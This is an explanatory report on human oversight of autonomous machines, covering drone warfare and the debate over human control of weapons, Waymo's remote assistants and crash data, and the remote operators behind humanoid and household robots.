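Unlike Patriot, most attack drones in Ukraine at first relied on a person for nearly everything. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone wears goggles that show the view from its camera and steers it into the target. This requires a continuous radio link, which both armies jam. Hills and buildings also block the signal as the drone descends, often just before it hits. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute, estimated in early 2025 that between 60% and 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets.

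One solution is to automate the last stretch of the flight. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the target in the camera images and steers the drone towards it, even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS estimated in 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, each hit would take fewer than two drones on average, instead of five to ten.

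Another solution to jamming keeps the pilot in control by replacing the radio link with optical fibre. Since 2024 both sides have used large numbers of drones that unwind a thin fibre behind them for ten kilometres or more. Jammers can't affect the fibre, and the picture stays clear until impact. The fibre adds weight and can snag or break, but it connects the pilot directly to the drone, as a cable connected Jason to its pilots in the deep sea. Jamming has therefore encouraged both more autonomy and better teleoperation.

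An FPV drone strike still takes several people, although software that recognises vehicles and helps with navigation is already routine. CSIS reports in *Defining Autonomy* that one strike typically takes three to six: a pilot for each drone in the group, someone watching the sensors and signs of jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive, and a commander who decides whether to attack. Under Directive 3000.09, a drone that homes in on a vehicle its pilot has marked would be semi-autonomous.

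Final guidance removes the chance to change one's mind. A drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour takes 36 seconds to reach a vehicle that the pilot marked from a kilometre away. If a civilian appears in that time, the pilot can turn the drone away only if the link still works. Fire-and-forget missiles have the same drawback, but Ukraine and Russia use drones on a much larger scale. According to CSIS, drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides.

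Russia seems to have gone furthest towards letting a drone choose its own targets. According to Ukrainian military intelligence, Russia's V2U drone navigates by comparing the ground with stored images and can search for targets by itself. A CSIS report calls it "fully autonomous" and argues that Russia is already learning from using such weapons in combat. But the same report states that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish, though Russia has come closest. This more cautious claim is easier to defend, because a wreck can show that a drone had the hardware to choose a target, but not how often it did so without a person.

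### Arguments over required human control

Much of the case for requiring human control comes from the laws of war. An attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians and people who are surrendering, and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The advantage of destroying a bridge depends on the commander's plan and may disappear if the enemy retreats, so a camera cannot measure it. A person has to make the judgment, and it has to remain valid until the weapon strikes. That is easier to ensure with a gun that fires within seconds than with a drone that searches for hours.

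Supporters of human control also worry about responsibility and scale. A court can try a soldier who deliberately shoots a civilian, but if a weapon selects the civilian because of an unforeseen flaw, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer may each have acted reasonably. The flaw would also be in every copy of the software, whereas soldiers do not all make the same mistake at once. Some go further and hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is.

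People who oppose a general requirement argue that a ship that waited for approval of every shot could respond too slowly and be sunk. Because links can be jammed, an army whose drones needed a constant link could also lose to one whose drones did not. Opponents also doubt that people are always safer. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, which had Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew decided to fire believing that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's own data showed that the aircraft was climbing.

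A requirement for human approval would also be hard to enforce. The same program can have one setting that requires approval and another that only allows a veto, as in Aegis. Inspectors can count missiles to check compliance with a nuclear treaty, but they could not tell by looking at a weapon which setting its owner would use in a war.

The need for speed is a convincing argument for autonomy in missile defence, but a much weaker one for attacks on buildings or people, where there is often time to wait. Jamming is a better reason to automate a drone's final guidance than to let it choose its target, since the pilot can still mark the target before the link fails. The Vincennes case shows that human control is not enough, but it does not show that software would have done better, since the Patriot computers also misidentified friendly aircraft. A rule requiring only that somebody press a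 button would have allowed both the Tornado and the airliner to be shot down.

A useful rule would have to give the person time and independent information. That is becoming harder where software also proposes the targets. Critics at a September 2026 hearing in Washington warned that AI could suggest targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person who approves hundreds of suggestions a day may examine only a few, despite being formally in the loop for all of them.

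In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed banning autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and supervision that allows a person to intervene in time. Phalanx could probably meet these conditions, but a Harpy on a long search over a city might not.

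### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. In 2023 they told a group of experts to draft the elements of a possible agreement by the convention's review conference in November 2026.

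The draft takes an approach similar to the Red Cross's, banning weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war and limiting others. It calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which is almost as flexible as the US directive's wording. Flexible wording makes agreement easier under the convention's consensus rule, which lets any member block a decision. The United States has long held that existing law is sufficient, and Russia also opposes a new treaty.

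Countries that want a treaty have therefore turned to the General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In November 2025 one of its committees voted 156 to 5 for further work on autonomous weapons, with the United States and Russia opposed. Such resolutions are not binding, and a treaty would have limited effect on these weapons if the countries that build most of them did not join.

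## Driverless taxis and their remote assistants

A driverless taxi can usually stop and wait for advice, which neither an airliner nor a ship's missile defence can do. A company can therefore remove the driver and keep people on call elsewhere. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, does this on the largest scale in the United States. It had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026). *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports* (Reuters, 2026) counts 15 US cities and lists planned services in London, Tokyo, Singapore and Canada.

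The cars give more than half a million rides a week. California accounted for about 357,000 a week in September, a record for the state and 50% more than a year earlier (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, another tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" and banned it, according to Sataua (2026) in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere, for the second time that year. It had allowed them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026) in *Waymo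 pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

### Other taxis and trucks

Tesla opened its taxi service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat of each car, and began removing these employees in January 2026. By late October its Houston zone covered roughly 250 square miles, about as much as Waymo added to its own zones in a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). The "Full Self-Driving" software in the cars Tesla sells to the public still requires a driver to watch the road constantly.

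Amazon's Zoox began carrying the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, in vehicles without steering wheels. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week by October 2025, and its competitor Pony.ai was aiming for one remote assistant per 30 cars.

Driverless trucks are less advanced than driverless taxis. Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with no one in the cab in spring 2025. Within weeks the truck's manufacturer asked Aurora to put a person back in the driver's seat, and Aurora agreed, although the software still did all the driving.

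### Why Google gave up on a human backup

In 2012, engineers at Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, had software that could drive on freeways while a person watched and stood ready to take over. They lent cars to Google employees who had promised to pay attention the whole time, and recorded them on camera. One employee turned around at 65 miles per hour to look in the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that others had napped, put on make-up or used their phones. Krafcik said people found it hard to take over because they had "lost contextual awareness".

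Google dropped the product and set out to build a car that would never need its passengers to drive. In 2014 it showed a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. Its reasoning was close to Bainbridge's, but the problem is worse in a car. An airline selects its pilots, trains them and puts two in the cockpit, and at cruising altitude they usually have some time to recover from a surprise. A car's owner has none of that training and may have only a second or two to react. Improving the software doesn't help until it needs no backup, because drivers who rarely see a mistake have less reason to watch.

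Companies testing unfinished software still needed somebody at the wheel, but this did not prevent a death in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. An Uber test car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 45 miles per hour at night when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 110 metres away, travelling at 20 metres per second, and could have stopped in roughly 30 metres of hard braking. But the software kept reclassifying her, from vehicle to unknown object to bicycle. With each change it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path.

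The software detected the coming collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed a one-second pause before any hard braking because false alarms had been causing needless emergency stops. They relied on the operator to act during that second. They had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while their software was driving. The first warning sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

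The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. Uber had put two people in each test car until late 2017, when it cut the number to one. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the immediate cause and listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

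Uber had assigned the operator the emergencies that its software could not handle, but the operator's ordinary work was to watch a car that almost always drove correctly. An attentive person could probably have prevented the crash, as could better software, which would have had 5.6 seconds to react. Waymo still puts specialists at the wheel for freeway tests, so the industry continues to depend on backup drivers, but passengers no longer have to fill that role.

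### How a car asks for help

Waymo moved the remaining human work out of the car and changed who starts it. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), a former Navy pilot at the company rejects a comparison with airline dispatchers, because dispatchers follow each flight and Waymo's assistants do not follow cars. An assistant sees a car only after it has sent a request, which usually goes like this:

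1. The software meets something ambiguous, such as a dark traffic light or a possible road closure, and sends a question. It keeps working on the problem, and most of the time it finds the answer before a person does.
2. An assistant opens the request and sees live video from the car's outside cameras, together with a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected. The assistant can also rewind the video.
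3. The assistant answers the question. In harder cases the assistant can mark a lane as closed, ask the car to use a particular lane, or draw a path for it to consider. The average wait from request to advice is a matter of seconds, Waymo told Congress.
4. The software compares the advice with what its sensors detect. It can then follow the advice or reject it, and it does the steering and braking either way.

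Any assistant can do this, but only a separate Waymo team in the United States handles crashes and contact with the emergency services. Only that team can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to get out of a traffic lane. Waymo said in February 2026 that the team had never done this outside training, according to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If nothing else works, someone has to go to the car and drive it away.

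A driverless taxi needs a fallback for when it loses its connection to a remote assistant. Several companies told Senator Edward Markey that a car that cannot reach an assistant in time is often designed to go to its minimal risk condition, typically by pulling over. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report by Markey's office on seven companies' answers, points out that this assumes the car can get off the road without advice. That assumption is usually fair on a city street, but weaker on a freeway with no hard shoulder or when the car has stopped because it can't work out which way is open.

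### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla told Senator Markey that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. They could move a stuck car without waiting for someone to arrive, but remote driving again makes control of the car subject to latency. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels about 1.3 metres in that time, enough to reach a pedestrian standing near the bumper.

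The companies gave these figures for the delay in one direction:

| Company | Typical delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, assistants in the US | 150 | Not listed |
| Nuro | 200 | Not listed |
| Waymo, assistants abroad | 250 | Not listed |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 to the car | Not listed |
| Zoox | Not listed | 333 |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

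A half-second delay hardly matters when an assistant is advising a stationary car. Markey's office treats the whole range of delays as a serious risk, which seems too strong for companies whose assistants never steer. The concern is more reasonable when the scene can change between the picture and the answer, for example if a school bus switches on its lights. Zoox told the senator that its cars would not act on outdated guidance that "conflicts with reality". Of the missing figures, Tesla's matters most because its remote staff can drive the cars.

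### Forty-three cars per assistant

Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any moment in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. That is a supervision ratio of about 43 cars per assistant. The cars gave more than 400,000 rides a week, so the time available for each ride was at most:

70 assistants × 10,080 minutes in a week ÷ 400,000 rides ≈ 1.8 minutes

The assistants can't have spent more than this on the average ride, and they probably spent much less. Some of the 70 deal with crashes and the emergency services, and others must be idle at any moment, or requests would queue whenever a few cars got stuck at the same time. The figure also doesn't show how many requests the assistants handled. An average of 30 seconds per ride could mean three ten-second questions on every trip, or a five-minute problem on one trip in ten.

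The ratio also doesn't show that Waymo's cars need less help than older ones. They drove over four million miles a week. If they averaged 15 miles per hour, which is a guess, they drove for about 267,000 hours, compared with 11,760 hours of assistants' time. So the assistants could have been helping up to 4.4% of the driving time. Kyle Vogt, then head of Cruise, said in 2023 that its cars got remote help 2–4% of the time. Cruise had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars.

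All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff step in. In a dispute over reporting rules, Waymo told California's Public Utilities Commission that only an expert review of each stop could show for certain whether the car needed the help it got. That is a reason to interpret the number carefully, but the companies could still publish how many requests their cars send.

Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 per 100 rides, or one every 206 miles, by Hubbard's figures. These are probably the "stoppage events" that the commission requires companies to report, which last at least two minutes and end only with outside help. If so, the count excludes questions that an assistant answers in a few seconds, and total requests could be many times higher.

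Even this partial count is far higher than the one call per 397 hours of driving that Goodall assumed for a driverless United States. At 15 miles per hour, 206 miles takes about 14 hours. The two figures measure different things, but if the newer one is closer to the real demand for help and calls are the same length, the country would need roughly half a million operators instead of 19,072.

The rate stayed at 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles from the second to the third quarter of 2026. Two quarters are too few to show a trend, and Waymo was also moving into new areas. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations their software was not prepared for. A company that expands quickly will find more such situations even while it fixes the old ones.

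The labour saving is still large. At 43 cars per assistant, a fleet of 20,000 would need about 470 assistants on duty. To fill those posts day and night, Waymo would have to employ roughly 2,000 people, or one for every ten cars. By the Air Force's count, a Reaper patrol took 170 people to keep one aircraft in the air. This comparison overstates Waymo's advantage, because the Waymo figure excludes the people who clean, charge and retrieve the cars and those who talk to passengers.

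About half the assistants work in the Philippines, where Waymo requires them to have a local driving licence but not an American one. Markey's office objects that these assistants have not passed a test on US road rules. Lower wages are presumably part of the reason for the arrangement, though Waymo says it helps staff a worldwide service around the clock.

### The San Francisco blackout

Waymo (2026) gave the Public Utilities Commission a timeline of the power cut of 20 December 2025, when its assistants fell behind on requests about dark traffic lights:

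- At about noon the first lights failed. For several hours the cars crossed the dark junctions without notable trouble.
- At about 3 p.m. Waymo began calling some cars back, because its own buildings were losing power.
- At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual number, and some cars had to wait at the junctions.
- At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo stopped taking passengers and hurried to park its cars or bring them back.

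Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, nearly two per car. The car drove on by itself after over 96% of these stops, and staff had to retrieve it after the rest, at most 63. Waymo knew of two cases in which police, firefighters or other emergency workers had moved a car.

Not every stop was at a dark light, and Waymo warns that the total includes cars held up by ordinary traffic. But the total is high for so small an area. If the stops in California's quarterly data are the same kind, Waymo's larger statewide fleet made about half as many, roughly 800, in an average 11 hours in the summer of 2026.

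The commission had also asked how long the stops lasted before Waymo took corrective action. The filing contains no durations, so a stop of just over two minutes counts the same as one of an hour. Without them, it is hard to judge Waymo's conclusion that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission to address.

The cars could get stuck even while their link to the assistants was working. They waited for permission, as a machine at level 5 of Sheridan's scale does, and waiting was a hazard because they were standing in junctions. A minimal risk condition would have meant stopping in a parking space. Waymo now tells its cars about power cuts and has added an alarm for sudden rises in questions about dark traffic lights. The alarm would probably have helped most on the day, because the lights had been out for five hours before the requests surged, and it took almost another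 hour to suspend the service.

### The school bus in Austin

In the second failure, an assistant answered promptly but incorrectly. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's software had trouble with this rule. In the case that led to a federal investigation in October 2025, a car stopped beside a bus and then drove around the front of it, near students who were getting off, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety. Reuters' *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that Texas officials counted at least 19 illegal passes in the school year before Waymo recalled its software in December 2025.

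NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo approached a bus that was picking up students on the other side of an undivided road. The weather was clear, and the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant a question, as its designers intended: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

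While the car waited, four other vehicles drove past the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

Markey's office uses the case to question whether the assistant had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an old picture. Both problems are less likely because the assistant was in the US. Waymo's foreign-licensed staff work abroad, and its connections to US centres are faster. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. The assistant may have been in a hurry and misread the picture, or the investigators may find a fault in the display or in the wording of the question.

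The case shows why the car's ability to reject advice is a limited safeguard. Software can reject an instruction to drive into a wall because the car's sensors detect the wall. But the car requested help with the bus because its software could not reliably interpret the signals, so it had little basis for overruling the person. The companies' assurance that a car will ignore dangerous advice is therefore most reliable for mistakes the car could have avoided without help.

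The NTSB is also investigating two more passes in Austin after the recall, one two days after this one, of a bus on a route for children with special needs, and another on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether the recall had worked. It said most of the incidents had happened after Waymo reported the repair complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*. That is encouraging, although schools were closed for the summer for part of that time.

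Remote assistance helps only when the software detects its own uncertainty. In the earlier bus case and on the freeway, the cars drove into situations where a person would have told them to stop. Lowering the threshold for asking would catch more of these situations, but it would also produce more requests, which can build up into a backlog as they did during the blackout.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

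None of these violations hurt anyone, so they do not appear in the injury statistics, which are very favourable to Waymo. The company's latest comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, in five metropolitan areas. Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, from which the approximate totals follow:

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
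|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 | −48% |

The last row accounts for nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Many of them presumably involve another driver hitting a Waymo from behind, which careful driving by the Waymo can only partly prevent.

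Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, from the reports that federal rules require of every driverless service. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of total mileage in the same counties, excluding freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police.

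That last correction raises the human rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. Without it, Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower than the human rate. The comparisons for serious injuries and airbag deployments use no such correction.

The choice of city has a larger effect. Waymo's injury rate per million miles is similar in San Francisco (0.67) and Los Angeles (0.86), but the human rates are 6.71 and 2.49, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Anyone who applies the overall 82% reduction to a new city assumes that its human drivers crash about as often as the average in the present five.

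Several criticisms concern who and what the comparison includes:

- The human figure covers all drivers, including drunk ones and those in old cars without modern safety equipment. The reinsurance company Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared insurance claims over about 25 million miles. Against cars from the model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo had 90% fewer claims for injuries, so newer equipment does not explain much of the gap.
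- A Waymo often has nobody inside to be injured. In California, 47.9% of its miles in the third quarter of 2026 were without a rider. But airbags inflate in an empty Waymo too, and the airbag figure shows a similar reduction.
- The data include almost no snow and no freeways. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also point to the cars' use of pre-mapped city roads and to the rarity of the worst crashes.
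- Waymo keeps changing its software. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Fortune that this makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by older versions.

Reimer's point is the hardest to answer. Waymo replies that most of the miles are recent because the fleet has grown so fast, and that splitting the data by software version would leave too few crashes to compare. Both are true, but an update can put a new fault into every car at once.

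The most striking number is also uncertain because it rests on only three serious crashes. If the estimate for human drivers is right, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%. Even the low end would be a large improvement on human driving. Peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers and public crash data provide strong evidence that its cars injure fewer people on city streets than human drivers do.

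The crash data reflect the whole service, including the remote assistants, so they do not show how safe the cars would be without that help. An assistant may prevent a crash by telling a car that a lane is closed, or cause one by misreading a school bus. After a Waymo struck a nine-year-old who was crossing a street near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, a remote agent called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

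Reimer concludes that what Waymo does "is not autonomous driving" but highly automated driving with many people behind the scenes. Waymo cites an independent audit that found its service autonomous by the industry's standards. Much of this disagreement is over what "autonomous" means, since somebody is always on call. Yet a Waymo needs much less supervision than most of the machines in the sea, in the air or on Mars. Nobody plans its route by hand, and on most trips nobody watches it drive.

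### How many miles would show a low death rate

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated how far would be enough. American drivers were then causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same rate, *r*, its chance of driving *n* miles without any death would be e^(−rn). The fleet has to drive until that chance falls to 5%:

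$$n=\frac{-\ln(0.05)}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx 275\text{ million miles}$$

A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. That would take 100 test cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not prove their cars safe by test driving before they sold them.

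Waymo reached 275 million miles by carrying passengers. It was less than four million miles short at the end of June 2026 and was driving over four million a week, so it would have passed that total in July. But the calculation requires a record without deaths, and at least two people have died in crashes that involved its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo and was then fatally struck by another car.

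With two deaths, the same test requires about 578 million miles. At its February 2026 pace, Waymo would need another year and a half to reach that distance, or less as the fleet grows, with no further deaths. For now the count is weak evidence either way, because a fleet with the average American death rate would be expected to have three deaths in 271 million miles, and would have two or fewer about 43% of the time.

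The test may also be unfair to Waymo. Other drivers' vehicles struck the Waymo in both fatal crashes, and the calculation doesn't account for fault. The national figure also counts each death once and divides by everyone's miles, whereas any fatal crash involving a Waymo counts in full against Waymo's miles alone. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, the overall rate is one crash per 200 miles, but each car's rate is one per 100. On the other hand, the national figure includes freeways and fast rural roads, where Waymo has driven little or not at all.

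The serious-injury figures are therefore the better evidence for now, because serious-injury crashes are more common than fatal ones and Waymo compares them with human driving in the same places. These figures make a lower death rate likely, but they cannot rule out a rare fault that kills several people at once, such as one that sends a car into a freeway construction site at full speed.

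## Remote operators behind humanoid, household and warehouse robots

Makers of general-purpose robots promise machines that could do almost any manual job in a home or factory, whereas a driverless taxi only has to drive. Tesla announced in October 2026 that it had started making its humanoid robot, Optimus, on a production line in California designed to make a million robots a year. 易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that on the same day Elon Musk told investors the robot still needed better AI, more reliable mechanics and a longer working life. Tesla does not expect to deliver Optimus to other companies until around the end of 2027, and it has not published how many it has made.

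### Why handling objects is harder than driving

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for the research group Epoch AI, found that robots already navigate reliably in many commercial settings, while most robots that handle objects remain in the lab. One reason is that handling objects requires more precision. A robot crossing a room can be 10 centimetres off course without harm, but a robot hand that misses a glass by that much can't pick it up.

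The other physical problem is contact, which a car has to avoid but a robot hand has to control. The hand must grip a glass firmly enough to hold it without breaking it. Simulations also reproduce driving more reliably than handling objects, so a robot hand needs more practice on real ones. Cloth is especially difficult because a towel has no fixed shape and no single correct place to hold it, as the robot maker Figure explains in *Helix Learns to Fold Laundry*.

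Household work also involves far more kinds of task than driving does, and practice at folding towels does little to prepare a robot for watering plants. On the road, lane markings and traffic lights show what a car should do and what other drivers will probably do. Homes have no equivalent rules that a robot could use to work out where a family keeps its toys or whether the shirt on a chair is dirty.

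These differences affect the kind of help a robot needs. A taxi's remote assistant can often solve the problem by answering a question, but a robot with its gripper caught in a sleeve may need someone to move its arm. However, a robot folding laundry can usually stop at any moment without endangering anyone, so its failures do little harm. This isn't true of every job. Rivière and Denain point out that mistakes in cooking often can't be undone because of the timing.

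### Three jobs for a remote person

The people behind these robots do three kinds of work:

- **Performing the task.** An operator, often wearing a virtual-reality headset, sees through the robot's cameras and moves its arms. This is teleoperation, and it takes one person's full attention for each robot.
- **Rescuing the robot.** The robot works by itself until it drops something or gets stuck. An operator then takes over briefly and hands control back.
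- **Demonstrating.** An operator performs the task while a computer records the camera images and the arm movements. The robot's software later learns to imitate them.

A company can use the recording of a rescue as a demonstration. Rescues cost the same week after week, while spending on demonstrations pays off only if the robot needs less help later.

### Optimus and the trouble with videos

On 10 October 2024, Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests at an event near Los Angeles. Elon Musk's presentation did not mention that people were helping them. When a guest asked one robot about this, the voice from its speaker admitted that a human was assisting it. Press reports later described extensive remote control, though the robots apparently walked by themselves. According to New Atlas, journalists and AI researchers questioned how much of Tesla's 2024 demonstrations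 came from the robots' own software.

A video shows what a robot did, but not who controlled it, how many failed attempts the company discarded, or whether the robot had practised in the same room. Token Runner's *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026) checked ten robot videos from six makers in October 2026. Three, all from Figure, were labelled as showing an autonomous robot. Five were unlabelled, one was partly labelled, and the last, from the home-robot company 1X, had no captions to check. None indicated when a person was steering.

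Tesla's plan for Optimus relies heavily on practice. It intends to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots for an "Optimus Academy", where they will repeat tasks and learn from demonstrations, video, and trial and error. In October 2026, Tesla said it would show Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed within one or two months. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*, reports that the hands remain the hardest part of the hardware and that XPeng and Boston Dynamics face similar obstacles.

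### Remote operators in the home

1X was more open about its operators. When it began taking orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it said remote staff would guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, and a person controlled everything she saw it do.

A year later, NEO still depended on remote operators. Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) describes a $20,000 robot that an operator in a headset controls. Mielnik wrote in July, in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (2026), that the first US homes would get NEO at the end of 2026, and in October it was still on pre-order. 1X has meanwhile given it new hands with a sense of touch. Vargas argues in *Home robots can already walk* (2026) that the hands won't be enough for everyday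 chores without reliable autonomy.

NEO is also available by subscription for $499 a month. If an operator earned $15 an hour, the subscription would cover about 33 hours of work a month, or just over an hour a day, with nothing left to pay for the robot. 1X therefore has a strong reason to make the operators unnecessary.

Weave Robotics relies less on remote staff. Its Isaac 0, a stationary laundry-folding robot, costs $7,999 or $450 a month. It folds T-shirts, shorts and long-sleeved tops by itself, and remote specialists make short corrections on harder items such as trousers and pillowcases, according to Trend Hunter's *Weave Robotics Unveiled the 'Isaac 0' Home Laundry Robot* (2026).

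The operators who make those corrections can see into the customer's home. Mielnik reports privacy concerns about NEO's operators. Weave's staff can use the cameras on the robot's head and wrists, according to eWeek's *Weave’s $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, though Weave says they get only limited video and no sound. Privacy matters more with the mobile Isaac 1, which makes beds and so takes its cameras into bedrooms. Noqta reports that the owner can physically disable the cameras when the robot is not in use. Weave planned the first deliveries in California for autumn 2026.

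### Published results from laundries, warehouses and factories

The figures from businesses are better than those from homes. In February 2026, Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that trains control models for other companies' robots, published results from Weave and the warehouse-robot company Ultra. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) summarises them, and Physical Intelligence also gives a figure for a full warehouse shift. Rivière and Denain cover the towel-folding company DYNA and Amazon's Vulcan, an arm that picks and stows goods. The humanoid-robot company Figure has described its robots' work at a BMW plant in South Carolina.

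| Robot and job | Published result | Human help |
|---|---|---|
| Weave, folding at a laundry | Autonomous 92% of the time | The other 8% |
| Ultra, packing customer orders | 165 items an hour; 96.4% autonomy over a full shift | The other 3.6% |
| DYNA, folding towels for ten businesses | Over 200,000 in three months, 99% of acceptable quality | No rate given; none in a separate 24-hour test |
| Figure, loading metal parts at BMW | About 1,250 hours and 90,000 parts | Target of zero interventions per shift; no result given |
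| Amazon's Vulcan, picking and stowing | Probably over 99% reliable | Calls a person in rare cases |

If Ultra's 96.4% is a share of time, people helped the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. By the fan-out formula, one person could look after up to 27 of these robots, or 12 at Weave's rate. Queues for help would lower both numbers. Ultra's robot needed help for about the same share of its time as Cruise's taxis did in 2023, but it doesn't block traffic when it gets stuck.

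Success rates that look similar can mean very different workloads. A robot that handles 300 items an hour fails on average every 20 minutes at 99% reliability, and every 3 hours and 20 minutes at 99.9%. Rivière and Denain's interviews with roboticists put warehouse picking in this range. Picking works well because the job is simple and the owner can design the building around the robot. Vulcan, for instance, works in an area without people and stays almost entirely in one place.

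The BMW figures are harder to judge without an intervention rate. The robots helped make more than 30,000 cars, according to Sacra, an investment research company, and Figure has since put 40 newer ones in the same plant. The expansion suggests that BMW found the trial worthwhile, but it doesn't show how much help the robots needed.

### How help becomes training data

A robot that only imitates expert demonstrations has a weakness. Experts seldom make the robot's mistakes, so their recordings don't show how to recover from them, and one small error can lead to another. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, describe how Physical Intelligence uses operators' corrections to fill this gap:

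1. The model learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot, and then from demonstrations of the particular task.
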